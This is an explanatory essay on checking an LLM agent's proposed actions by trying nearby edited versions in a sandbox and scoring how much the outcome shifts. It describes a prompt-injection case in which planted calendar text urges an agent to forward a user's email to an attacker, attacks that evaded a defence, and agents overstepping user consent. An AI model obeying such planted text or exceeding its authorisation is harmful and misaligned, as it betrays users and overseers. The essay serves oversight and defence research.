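# Testing a language model agent's plan by trying nearby alternatives before it runs

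## What the method does and why it avoids failure labels

A language model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, calling software tools and reading what they return. Some of these tools delete files, issue refunds or run scripts, and mistakes with them can be hard to undo. One possible safeguard is to hold such an action back, try slightly different versions of it in a copy of the environment, and measure how much the results differ. If a small change to the action would produce a very different result, the overseer (a person, or a program acting for one) reviews the action before it can run. This check doesn't require a collection of past failures. However, nobody appears to have published a test of exactly this check on software agents, so the case for it rests mostly on studies of its parts.

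### The agent loop

*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop followed by agents that browse websites. Agents that work in a terminal or a database follow much the same loop. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a web page or the output of a command, writes some text about what to do next, and produces an action. The surrounding software executes the action, and the agent receives a new observation. The complete record, from the user's request to the last step, is called a trajectory.

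The state is everything in the environment that affects what an action will do, such as the files on a disk, the rows in a database and the permissions of an account. The agent usually sees only part of it. A proposed action is a tool call, command or short plan that the agent has suggested but the software has not yet executed. A mutating action is a proposed action that would change the environment if executed, and these are the ones worth checking.

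A rollout is one run of the environment from a given state after a given action, whether or not the agent continues afterwards. A counterfactual rollout starts from the same state but replaces one action with another. The natural place to run one is a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where deleting something doesn't affect anything people need. Where no copy exists, a world model can predict the result. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models for text-based agents, defines them as functions that take a state and a candidate action and return a description of the next state, and calls this role "explicitly counterfactual".

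In a hypothetical case, a server's disk is nearly full, and a user asks an agent to free some space. The application is in the directory `/srv/app`, and its old logs are in `/srv/app/old-logs`. The agent proposes to delete the old logs. Moving them to an archive on another machine would free the same space and keep the logs. If the delete command left off `/old-logs`, it would remove the whole application directory and take down the service.

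### The check in five steps

1. Snapshot the state. The overseer saves a copy of the environment, so that every run can start from the same place.
2. Generate nearby alternatives. An edit rule makes one small, stated change to the proposed action, such as changing an argument or dropping a step. In the disk example, swapping "delete" for "move" is one edit and shortening the path is another.
3. Run or predict each version. The overseer executes the original action and every alternative in separate copies of the snapshot, or has a world model predict what each would do.
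4. Compare the outcomes. The overseer picks an outcome measure, such as files lost or money moved, and summarises how far it shifts across the alternatives. That summary is the sensitivity score.
5. Allow the action, stop it, or ask a person.

Asking a person every time is not a good alternative because people stop reading the questions. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

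Replaying a run with one piece changed is already an established way to study agents after the event. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, write the contribution of a single event *e* to a trajectory *τ* as

ΔU(*e*) = U(*τ*) − U(*τ*[*e* → ∅]),

where U is how well the run did and the last term is how well it does when a neutral baseline replaces *e* and the rest runs again. They warn that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services can spoil the comparison, which is why it needs environment snapshots and fixed random seeds as well as the text of the run. The check on a proposed action performs the same operation earlier. At that point nobody knows whether the run will succeed, so the overseer can only compare the possible outcomes with one another.

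### Why failure labels are scarce

The more common approach is to collect actions that went wrong and build a detector from them. Each action needs a failure label, which is a record by a person or an automatic checker that the run failed or did harm.

Serious failures are rare, even at a company whose staff use agents all day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that examines the agent's riskier commands before they run and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees' work, but had only 52 real cases of the agent overstepping what a user wanted. (The two sets were collected separately, so 52 in 10,000 is not a failure rate.) To collect each of those cases, an agent had to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody had to capture and label it. The classifier missed 17% of the 52 cases,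 or about nine actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

One way around this is to create synthetic failures. Anthropic generated 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and the classifier missed 5.7% of them. This may mean synthetic failures are easier to catch than real ones, but the comparison is loose because the two sets also differ in the kind of harm.

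Failure labels are even harder to get for a new tool. When a company first connects its agent to a refunds system, the agent has made no bad refunds to learn from, and the first ones will cost the company money. But the company can have a test copy of the system from the start.

Deciding which actions to label as failures is also difficult. The final result often shows that a run failed, but it doesn't show which action caused the failure, and a check on individual actions requires that information. Pan and colleagues point out that a failed run may begin with good steps that also occur in successful runs, so labeling all of its steps as failures gives a detector contradictory training examples. They label the first critical error that the agent never corrects. But that label depends on later steps, so nobody can know it when the agent proposes the action.

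Even after a run has failed, it is hard to find the step that caused the failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts search the logs of failed runs for the "decisive" error, in 184 annotation tasks. An error is decisive if correcting that one action, with everything before it unchanged and later actions free to adjust, would turn the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest is counted as the decisive one. Each expert spent between 23 and 31 hours on the work and was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own annotations. *DoVer* (2025), a study of automatic debugging for agents, puts the initial disagreement in that dataset at about 20%. It also describes runs in which the agents make several attempts at a task, each with its own mistake, and calls the search for a single responsible step in such runs "inherently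 ambiguous".

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured agreement among experts using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In the first round, the experts reached 0.72 on which component of the system was responsible and 0.64 on which step was.

Failure labels differ partly because researchers ask their annotators different questions. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent, assigned to check facts, misses the error. Zhang and colleagues would blame the invention, because correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would blame the verifier, because the run was still recoverable until the verifier missed the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) looks for the earliest step at which the state deviated in a way that led to the failure, and notes that correcting this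 step would not necessarily have prevented the failure.

Clear instructions help annotators agree. *TrajAudit* (2026) reports agreement of 0.78 on a similar scale, Cohen's kappa, between two annotators who applied one guideline to failed coding runs. Language models can also do some of the labelling. Pan and colleagues used one as a judge on 150 runs, and 80% of its choices fell within one step of the human label. Disagreement among annotators is therefore a fairly weak reason to give up on labels. The shortage of failures is a better one, because neither annotators nor an automatic judge can label runs that have not happened yet.

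### The hypothesis

Instead of labels, the check relies on the hypothesis that an action is more likely to deserve review if small edits to it would greatly change the outcome. Reinforcement learning researchers have a related notion, criticality, for moments when the choice of action matters most. Similarly, a pharmacist double-checks a dose when a misplaced decimal point could kill the patient, even if the prescription is right. The agent's command to delete the old logs is also right as written, but omitting one path element would make it delete the application. If the agent had proposed moving the logs instead, the same slip would have moved the application, and an administrator could have moved it back.

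This reasoning is incomplete, however, because the sensitivity score estimates only the damage a slip would do. The expected loss from slips is roughly that damage multiplied by the chance that the agent has slipped. If agents hardly ever made the kind of mistake that the edits imitate, a high score would mostly flag accidents that never happen.

There is some evidence that agents do make such mistakes. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, breaks down the failures of its best-performing system, which failed 101 of 420 tasks. Of the failures visible in the database, 60% were writes to the wrong record or with the wrong value. When the system gave a wrong answer, it had typically picked the wrong one of two similarly named records or searched with a slightly wrong filter. An edit rule that swaps one argument for a similar one would imitate these errors quite closely. Another 28%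 of the database failures were required writes that the system never made, which no check on proposed actions can catch. Anthropic gives a similar case from its own incident log. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, chose the closest match by name and tried to delete it.

Liu and Li observe that incorrect writes and deletions use few tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge) but do disproportionate harm, so a step's length or expense is a poor guide to its danger.

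An agent can also do harm without making a slip. Anthropic separates honest mistakes, where the agent misjudges how far an action's effects reach, from overeager behaviour, where it understands the goal but does something the user would not have approved. The hypothesis fits honest mistakes best. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not mentioned overwriting the shared history, and comparing outcomes cannot show whether that user would mind. Prompt injection, in which text planted in a file or web page hijacks the agent, raises the same difficulty because the agent may carry out the attacker's instruction without making a slip.

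A low score can also mislead. Suppose the agent in the disk example has logged in to the wrong server. Every nearby version of its command may then do about the same damage, so the score stays low.

The check also requires human judgement, such as deciding that losing files matters more than losing minutes, or how much money is too much to move. Computing the score requires no labelled failures, but some are needed to test whether it identifies harmful actions.

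### Origins in software testing

Software testers have been making small deliberate changes to programs for nearly half a century. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed that tests that uncover simple errors in a program are often good at uncovering far more complex ones, and named this the coupling effect. Their technique, mutation testing, relies on this effect. The tester makes a single change to the source code, such as turning a plus into a minus, and runs the existing tests on the altered program, or "mutant". If the mutant passes, the tests are missing something. The tester keeps adding tests until they detect every mutant (Cummings, 2019, *Development and Analysis of Mutation Testing*).

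Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, stated the assumption behind the method, the "competent programmer hypothesis", that a competent programmer's program is either correct or close to one that is. Under this assumption, a tester can concentrate on ruling out the close alternatives. For programs in the form of decision tables, which list conditions and the actions that follow from them, they proved that tests which catch all the very small changes also catch the larger ones. The proof has restrictions, and the result can fail when different rules in a table may lead to the same actions, as they showed with a pair of tables.

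An overseer who edits an agent's action relies on two assumptions. The first is that the agent is roughly right, so its likely errors are close to the action it chose. The second is that small edits can stand in for larger mistakes. Neither is guaranteed with a language model, because it can misread the task altogether.

The check on an agent evaluates an action, so it is closer to a technique that Jeffrey Voas developed around 1990 than to mutation testing, which evaluates tests. *PIE* (Voas, 1992) estimates three probabilities for a section of a program: that the program executes it (execution), that it affects the data state, meaning the values the program is holding at that moment (infection), and that the resulting data state affects the output (propagation). *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research* (Voas and Miller) describes how to estimate propagation.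 The tester runs the program on a random input, halts it just after the chosen location, puts a random value into one variable, and lets the program resume to see whether the output is affected. If it is affected in 3 runs out of 10, the estimate is 0.3. *Predicting where faults can hide from testing* (Voas, Morell and Miller, 1991) already uses the name "sensitivity analysis".

The method has most of the five steps if we replace the altered variable with an agent's action and the output with an outcome measure. It also does not need labels. Voas (1990), in *A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis*, stresses that the method needs neither a specification of the program nor an oracle, meaning a source of correct outputs. It needs neither because it compares the program's behaviour with and without the disturbance.

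Voas, however, had the opposite purpose. He was searching for insensitive locations, where an error affects the output so little that testing can miss it, because testers want to find errors before release. An overseer is about to let the action run on real files, and so worries about the places where an error would make a large difference.

Voas's concern with hidden errors still applies to the choice of outcome measure. Voas and Miller warn about operations that map many inputs to few outputs, such as taking the remainder after dividing by a small number, because they hide differences between inputs. They advise designers to let a module expose more of its internal state. A crude outcome measure hides differences in the same way. If the overseer of the nearly full server records only whether the disk has free space afterwards, then deleting the logs, archiving them and removing the whole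 application all get the same recorded outcome.

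## Choosing which alternatives count as nearby

The sensitivity score depends on which alternatives the overseer tries. In the disk example, the command looks harmless if every alternative changes only the age of the logs to delete, but dangerous if one of them shortens the path. So the overseer needs edit rules that imitate mistakes the agent could make.

### Five edit rules

*UnifiedPlayers* (Liao, Zhao and Cao, 2026) uses five rules that cover most of the obvious small changes: change an argument, drop a step, swap two steps, substitute a tool, and stop early. It uses them to train models rather than to judge risk. The system trains three models together. One sets mathematics problems, another solves them with the help of Python code, and the third writes short programs, called verifiers, that check the solutions. To discourage verifiers that accept everything, the system makes five altered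 copies of each solution, one per rule, and rewards verifiers that reject them. The trained verifiers distinguished originals from altered copies with 84.2% accuracy. All five rules need some adapting before an overseer can apply them to tool calls.

Suppose the agent with the nearly full disk proposes copying all logs older than 30 days to an archive machine, then deleting them from the server.

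One way to make a nearby alternative is to change an argument. The rule in *UnifiedPlayers* picks one number in the code at random, moves it up or down by 1 or 2 if it is a whole number or by 5% if it is a decimal, and reruns the code. In one example, the code searches the multiples of 30 for the smallest one written only with the digits 0 and 2. Changing the search's step from 30 to 31 changes the answer from 2220 to 2200. Applied to the disk plan, the rule would change 30 days to 28, 29, 31 or 32, which affects only a few logs. It would never change the path, because it only changes numbers.

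The right step size also depends on what the number means. In a refunds tool, a 5% change turns a refund of $50.00 into $47.50 or $52.50, which hardly matters. Changing order number 1042 by 1 sends the money to a different customer. Neither step size reproduces a misplaced decimal point, which would make the refund $500.

One kind of nearby alternative **drops a step** from the plan. Liao and colleagues remove only steps of written reasoning, never code, because removing code would leave its output in the record unexplained. An overseer is more interested in missing tool calls. Agents do leave out steps, as the missing writes in the OfficePrism study showed. If the agent skips the copying step in the disk plan, it deletes the only copy of the logs.

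**Swap two steps.** This rule exchanges two neighbouring steps and keeps each step's code with its output. In the disk plan, the agent would delete the logs first and then find nothing to copy. Many swaps fail because the later call needs something the earlier one returns.

**Substitute a tool.** In *UnifiedPlayers*, this rule only relabels a piece of Python code as a different language, leaving the code and its recorded output unchanged. The verifier then has an inconsistency to catch, but there is no new outcome for an overseer to measure. *CIPO* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) makes a more useful substitution. Its agents can use single tools or skills, which bundle several tools into one call. The training system finds a point where both would work, swaps one for the other, and lets the same agent continue. The difference in results then helps to train the agent. In a pilot analysis, the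 skill did better in 37% of the states examined, the single tool did better in 21%, and the two were comparable in the rest. An overseer could likewise limit substitutions to tools that can do the same job from the same state, such as moving the logs instead of deleting them.

Whether an alternative counts as substituting a tool or changing an argument depends on how the developer has defined the tools. A server might offer `delete_file` and `move_file`, or a single `file_operation` tool with an argument set to "delete" or "move". The agent can confuse the two operations under either design, but the test would generate that alternative by substituting a tool in the first and by changing an argument in the second. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) studies redesigns of this kind, including one that merges several tools and moves the choice between them into an argument.

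One nearby alternative is the same plan stopped partway. Liao and colleagues cut the solution off at a random step and add a made-up wrong answer, such as zero or a number one away from the right one, but an overseer doesn't need the made-up answer. If the disk plan stops after the copying, the disk stays full but nobody loses anything. Interrupting a plan that drops a database table and then restores it from a backup is much worse, because stopping between those steps leaves the table missing.

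### Why similar text is a poor guide

It may seem natural to call an alternative nearby if its text differs little from the original. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, measure edits this way when they repair failed runs. A language model proposes three lightly corrected versions of a step, and the system reruns the rest of the task or predicts how it would end. Among the versions that turn failure into success, it keeps the one with the highest minimality score:

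Minimality = (*m* / *L*) × (1 − (|*x*| − |*y*|) / 2*L*),

where |*x*| and |*y*| are the numbers of tokens in the original and edited steps, *L* is the larger of the two, and *m* is the number of positions where the tokens match. This makes sense for repairs, where the aim is to keep most of the agent's work.

It works badly as a guide to consequences. Suppose the agent proposes `rm -r /srv/app/old-logs`, which deletes the old-logs directory and everything in it. If we count each word and each part of the path as one token, the formula gives these scores:

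| Edited command | Minimality | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `find /srv/app/old-logs -delete` | 0 | Deletes the old logs, exactly as before |
| `rm -r /srv/app` | 0.72 | Deletes the whole application |
| `rm -r /srv/app/old-log` | 0.80 | Fails, because no such directory exists |
| `rm -r /srv/app /old-logs` | 1 | Deletes the whole application, because of one stray space |

A real model's tokens would give somewhat different numbers, but the problem would remain. The command with the least similar text has the same effect as the original, while adding a single character to the original produces a command that destroys the application. A better test of nearness is whether the agent could plausibly have produced the alternative by mistake.

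### Edits made by rule and fresh samples

Rule-based edits show what a slip would do. To see what else this agent might have done, an overseer can return it to the same state and ask it to choose again. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the agent may propose something different.

Both appear among the five interventions that Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, defines for finding the step that caused a failure. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, adopts the same five. Shah's main example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The interventions could apply to that case as follows:

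| Intervention | What changes | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the action | The same agent chooses again from the same state | See whether it still decides to refund |
| Force an action | The investigator picks the action | Refund half the amount |
| Force an observation | A tool returns something else | The order lookup shows a cheaper item |
| Alter the context | The history before the step changes | Remove the planted instruction |
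| Alter the policy | A different model takes over from this step | See whether the other model would refund |

After each intervention, the agent makes all its later decisions again. Rule-based edits belong in the second row because the overseer picks the action.

Mahale mostly resamples, and rejects removing steps because removal puts the system into a condition it would not normally reach. That is a fair objection to the rule that drops a step, but it matters less here. Mahale aims to explain a decision an agent has already made, while an overseer wants to know how much damage a mistake would do, and skipping a step is a common mistake. The objection still holds for steps the agent would practically never skip.

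Resampling can also miss a step's effect, because an agent that would choose the same action every time produces identical samples. Mahale demonstrates this with a small artificial chain of four steps. When one step copied an earlier choice, resampling it produced an effect of exactly zero, even though that step still determined half of the outcome. Mahale calls such a zero "the absence of a measurement". Resampling would give the same zero for an agent that is completely sure it should delete `/srv/app`, so an overseer who relies on fresh samples should also report how many of them differed from the original.

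Edits that the agent did not produce itself may have little effect on its behaviour. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared ways of changing sentences in a model's written reasoning, in scenarios where the model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten sentences, and sentences borrowed from other models or contexts, had little effect on how often it did either. Sentences resampled from the model itself had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour. The borrowed sentences often read as out of place, and the model ignored or quickly overrode them.

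This matters if the agent continues after the edit, since it may notice an odd step and repair it. It matters less for the edited action, because a file system will carry out a deletion whether or not it fits the agent's earlier reasoning. Edits made by rule therefore seem better for the main score. Fresh samples are a useful addition because they can reveal slips nobody thought to list. If one sample in twenty leaves off the end of the path, the overseer has direct evidence that this agent makes that mistake.

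### Replaying the agent's random choices

A fresh sample may differ from the original only because sampling is random. This is a problem if the overseer has changed the agent's instructions and wants to know what the change did. Token-level counterfactuals keep the sampling randomness the same as in the original.

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token *v* a score, ℓ<sub>*v*</sub>. Ordinary sampling converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The Gumbel-max method gets the same probabilities in a different way. It draws a separate random number *g*<sub>*v*</sub> for each token from a particular bell-shaped distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the highest total:

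next token = argmax<sub>*v*</sub> (ℓ<sub>*v*</sub> + *g*<sub>*v*</sub>).

All the randomness is now in the numbers *g*<sub>*v*</sub>. In the procedure *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes, the researcher records these numbers, changes the model's input, and reruns the model with the same numbers. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) developed the approach earlier.

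Suppose "delete" has a score of 1.0 and a random draw of 0.2, while "move" has a score of 0.5 and a draw of 0.9. The totals are 1.2 and 1.4, so the agent writes "move". The overseer then rewords the request, and the scores rise to 1.5 and 0.7. With the same draws, the totals are 1.7 and 1.6, so the agent writes "delete". Only the wording changed, so it caused the switch. With this method, the original token can lose only to a token that has become more likely relative to it, a property the method's developers call counterfactual stability.

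Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, applied the idea to an agent that configures a mobile phone network. They edited the operator's request, replayed the agent's random numbers, and ran the new configuration in a simulator. The average error for network throughput was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run on the system itself. The test favours replay somewhat, because the correct answer also came from a run that kept the original randomness.

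Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that token-level replay preserves the token but not its meaning. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. Replaying the choice with a lion instead makes option 2 more likely, but option 2 is now to face the animal. The replay makes a cautious agent appear brave because the options are numbered differently. The same problem can arise when a tool-using agent chooses the third search result or clicks on element 17 of a web page.

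Another method describes the action in terms that apply across situations, such as "cautious" or "courageous". It works out how the description would change in the new situation, then picks an action that fits the new description. It needs only samples from the model, whereas the token-level method needs access to the model's scores.

One test altered the language model GPT-2 XL so that biographies it had written about men would be about women. The person's profession changed in 40% of cases with the token-level method and in 4% with the category-based method. This comparison somewhat favors the category-based method, because it was set to preserve the profession. When a language model chose the categories instead, the rates were 38% and 12%. The models were also small and old. An overseer might usefully describe an action by whether it destroys data, but somebody has to choose that description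 and check that it is applied correctly.

### Editing the context instead of the action

When the overseer edits the agent's context and leaves the action alone, the test shows what the proposed action depends on, but not how much damage a slip would do. This can help with prompt injection, which doesn't have to involve a slip.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, built a defence on this idea. It acts after a tool has returned some content and before the agent's next action runs. The system saves the agent's state and replays the decision with four versions of the context:

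| Request | Tool output |
|---|---|
| The user's own | As returned |
| A fixed probe | As returned |
| A fixed probe | Cleaned |
| The user's own | Cleaned |

The probe has the model check whether any text in the tool output is meant to control it. If so, the model must quote that text and give the action it would lead to. The system makes the cleaned version by deleting only the quoted passages. In all four replays, the agent proposes actions without running any tools.

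The system then compares the proposals. Two proposals match only if they name the same tools with the same arguments. The main signal is

*S* = (share of replays with the user's request and the original output that give the proposed action) − (share with the user's request and the cleaned output that give it).

With one replay of each version, *S* is 1 if the action disappears when the suspicious text is removed, and 0 if it remains. The system raises an alarm on this signal only if the action from the probe also disappears after cleaning. Two further rules check for a gradual shift over three consecutive tool results and for a planted action that appears later. After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned context.

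In one test case, a user asked for a lunch event in the calendar, and the description of an existing event contained an instruction to forward the user's unread email to an attacker. For two steps, the agent worked on the user's task, and it still proposed the same actions when the system removed the planted text. At the third step, it proposed reading the unread email. It no longer proposed this when the planted text was removed, so the system withheld the action, and the agent went on to create the lunch event.

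Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant text to hijack agents doing office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Without a defence, attacks succeeded on average 26% to 39% of the time, depending on the model. With AgentSentry, none of the 949 attacks succeeded on any of the three models. The system wrongly intervened in 2, 4 and 5 of 97 harmless tasks on the three models (2.06% to 5.15%).

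Attacks were harder to stop in longer tasks, where 11 of 96 succeeded when the planted text had to survive many steps before taking effect or arrived in pieces. Another test used attacks designed to get around AgentSentry. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, two also got past AgentSentry. Both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so the output contained no instruction to remove. Editing the recipient in the proposed action might still flag such a message, because the outcome depends so heavily on that value.

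The tests also show how much the choice of edit matters. In one set of 560 tasks, 21% of attacks succeeded when the team replaced the probe with a simple paraphrase, and 20% succeeded when they deleted the tool instructions instead. Both results were nearly as bad as turning the cleaning off, which let 22.5% of attacks succeed.

Even a well-targeted edit may not sway a confident agent. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) inserted a sentence into an agent's reasoning saying that its second choice was correct. The more confident the agent was, the less the sentence shifted it. Other edits change the agent's tools or model. *AgentAssay* (2026), for example, removes a tool, adds misleading descriptions or swaps in another model. These edits test the agent's general robustness but provide little information about a single proposed action.

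### Choosing a set of rules

No published study appears to settle which rules work best for this check, but the evidence above suggests a procedure:

1. **List plausible slips for each tool.** For a delete command, these might be a missing path element, a stray space, a neighbouring directory and a wildcard that matches too much. For a refund, they might be a customer with a similar name, a misplaced decimal point and a second refund on the same order. A language model can suggest more, much as Bonagiri and colleagues use one to suggest corrections.

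2. **Discard calls that fail validation.** If the refunds system rejects any refund larger than the order, that slip can do no harm. The overseer should still count the rejected calls, because a tool that rejects eight slips in ten is safer than one that accepts them all.

3. **Remove edits that change nothing.** Adding a slash to the end of `/srv/app/old-logs` gives the same command in different text. Software testers call such a change an equivalent mutant, and no test can detect it. The overseer can find many of these before running anything, by converting both calls to a standard form and comparing them.

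An edit that changes the call should stay in the set even if the measured outcome stays the same. The slip may make no difference to the action's outcome, or the outcome measure may be too crude to show the difference. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) faces a similar ambiguity when it alters one stage of a security filter and a benchmark shows no difference. It attributes this to the benchmark only if that stage had been making useful distinctions on enough harmless inputs.

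4. **Fix the weights in advance.** Suppose nine edits change the age of the logs and lose no extra files, while one shortens the path and loses 40,000. The average loss is 4,000 files. With only one edit of each kind it is 20,000, although the proposed command is the same. Ideally, the weights would reflect how often the agent makes each slip. Where nobody knows, the overseer can give each kind of slip equal weight, however many edits it produces. Choosing the weights after seeing the results would allow almost any score. Mahale reports a related problem from a companion study of claims about the inner workings of models, in which 73.2% of pairs of defensible analyses reached opposite conclusions.

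5. **Report the rules and weights with the score.** A reviewer needs to know which slips the overseer tried, how many the tool rejected, and how much each one counted. Scores from different sets of rules are not comparable, and a redesigned tool needs a new list of slips even if it does the same job.

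## Scoring the change in outcomes

In its basic form, the sensitivity score is the average distance between each alternative's outcome and the original plan's. An outcome can be, for example, the number of files lost in a run.

### The score and its variants

Let *Y*<sub>0</sub> be the outcome of the proposed action and *Y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *Y*<sub>*n*</sub> the outcomes of the alternatives. Each alternative has a weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub>, and the weights add up to 1. The score is

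*S* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub> · *d*(*Y*<sub>*i*</sub>, *Y*<sub>0</sub>),

where *d* is a distance between two outcomes. If the outcome is a single number, *d* can be the size of the difference, ignoring its sign.

Suppose the agent with the nearly full disk proposes to delete every file older than 30 days in `/srv/app/old-logs`, which would lose 40 files. The overseer tries five edits with equal weights (all the numbers are invented):

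| Edit | Files lost | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 29 days instead of 30 | 42 | +2 |
| 31 days instead of 30 | 39 | −1 |
| 20 days instead of 30 | 55 | +15 |
| 28 days instead of 30 | 46 | +6 |
| `/srv/app` instead of `/srv/app/old-logs` | 200 | +160 |

The mean absolute change is (2 + 1 + 15 + 6 + 160) / 5 = 36.8 files, of which the path edit contributes 32. The median change is only 6, because a single extreme value barely affects a median. The median is a poor choice here because the extreme value is the slip that would delete part of the application. It is useful when extreme values are measurement errors.

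The **one-sided** score counts only extra losses:

*S*<sup>+</sup> = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub> · max(*Y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *Y*<sub>0</sub>, 0).

For the deletion, the one-sided score is 36.6, slightly less than before, because the 31-day edit spares a file and now counts as zero. This score is the right one when everyone agrees which direction is worse and the overseer wants to know how much damage a slip would do. The two-sided score is better when the outcome has no obvious bad direction, as with a changed recipient or delivery date. It also detects cases where a slightly different action would have done far less damage.

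The **maximum** is the largest change under any edit, here 160 files. It suits actions where one particular result would be unacceptable however unlikely, or where the weights are mostly guesswork. Unlike the mean, it doesn't fall when harmless edits are added. But it can rise as the overseer tries more edits, so a long list can make an action look worse. It also depends on a single alternative, so one unlucky run can distort it.

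Now suppose the agent proposes one of two other plans. In the first, it moves the old logs to an archive machine, and none of the edits causes any file to be lost. In the second, it has misread the task and proposes to delete all of `/srv/app`, which holds 1,000 files. The overseer tries three edits that change only the spelling of that command: adding a slash at the end, putting quotation marks around the path, and replacing `-r` with `-R`. All three edited commands still delete 1,000 files.

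| Plan | Files lost as proposed | Mean | Maximum | One-sided mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the old logs | 40 | 36.8 | 160 | 36.6 |
| Archive the old logs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the application, three spelling edits | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the application, one path edit added | 1,000 | 192.5 | 770 | 0 |

With the spelling edits alone, the worst plan gets the same score as the safest one. The fourth row adds an edit that points the command at a neighbouring directory with 230 files. This edit changes the loss by 770, so the mean change over the four edits is 192.5, or 770 if the overseer first discards the three edits that change nothing. The one-sided score is still zero because this edit would reduce the damage.

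The simplest remedy is to report the action's own loss next to the score. A reviewer who sees "1,000 files lost, sensitivity 0" will not mistake the plan for a safe one. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for treating the size of the consequences as a separate quantity. It simulated agents' tool calls and compared rules for choosing which calls get extra scrutiny. Failures with serious consequences occurred in 14.75% of task runs when calls were ranked by the estimated chance of failure, and in 4.38% when they were ranked by the estimated size of the consequences. The second rule used the same amount of computing but led to twice as many requests for human approval. The simulation favored that rule by counting only failures above a certain level of consequence. The team also assumed, rather than measured, how well each kind of scrutiny works.

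Measuring the loss caused by the action itself takes one more rollout, in which the agent does nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses this comparison to train agents to avoid side effects. After each step, the method compares the actual state with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at that step. It also runs both versions forward for a while, because some damage comes late. A vase that the agent puts on a conveyor belt may not break until later, and a server with a missing configuration file may work until somebody restarts it.

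However, doing nothing can be a harmful baseline. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car on a winding road crashes if the driver does nothing, so an agent that spills coffee in the car seems to have caused no extra damage. On the nearly full server, doing nothing may let the disk fill up and stop the application, so an action that also stops it would seem to do no extra harm.

### Someone has to choose the outcome measure

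Even without failure labels, the overseer must still decide what to count. The archive plan scores zero because the outcome measure is files lost. If an edit shortened the plan's path, the agent would move the application to the archive machine. No file would be lost, but the service would go down. If the measure were minutes of downtime, the archive plan could be as sensitive as the deletion plan. Shah's method for replaying agent runs also leaves this decision to the user, whom Shah expects to supply a function that scores each run between 0 and 1.

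The main options differ in how much somebody has to decide beforehand:

| Outcome measure | Decisions needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference in state | Which changes to ignore | Treats trivial and serious changes alike |
| Broken rules, such as "no protected file changes" | What to protect | Misses damage to anything not on the list |
| Money, records or users affected | What to count and how to weight it | Hides what kind of harm occurred |
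| Loss of reachable states | Which states people may want to return to | Hard to compute, and ignores harm that someone can later undo |

Scoring by **raw differences** requires the fewest decisions. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tests agents in copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar. It saves every database table before and after a run and lists the rows the agent added, deleted or modified. It ignores a few fields that change automatically, such as the time of the last update. A task author lists the changes the task should produce, and any other change counts as a side effect and fails the run.

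An overseer could make the same comparison without listing the expected changes, by counting the rows that differ between the final states of the original plan and an alternative. Comparing individual rows or files also catches differences that totals miss. For example, if an edit makes the agent delete 40 current application files instead of 40 old logs, both versions lose 40 files, so the totals match, but a file-by-file comparison finds 80 differences. However, the raw count is the same for a corrected spelling in a customer's name and a changed bank account number, since each modifies one row.

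**Rules** avoid this by specifying which changes matter. If the rule is that no application file outside the log directory may change, the outcome is 1 when a run breaks the rule and 0 when it doesn't. The sensitivity score is the weighted share of alternatives whose outcome differs from the original's. When the original action is deleting the old logs, one alternative in five breaks the rule, so the score is 0.2. If the original action itself breaks the rule, as removing the application does, the overseer can stop it without trying any alternatives.

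Rules can also cover what the user has permitted. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark of email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of changes the user has authorised. The outcome is the set of changes the agent makes outside that list. If the user asks the agent to cancel one meeting and it also cancels the rest of the series, the extra cancellations are unauthorised. Eleven models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of their runs. Even among runs that met the user's goal, the share was 12.8%, though it was 4.1% in tasks with an unambiguous request.

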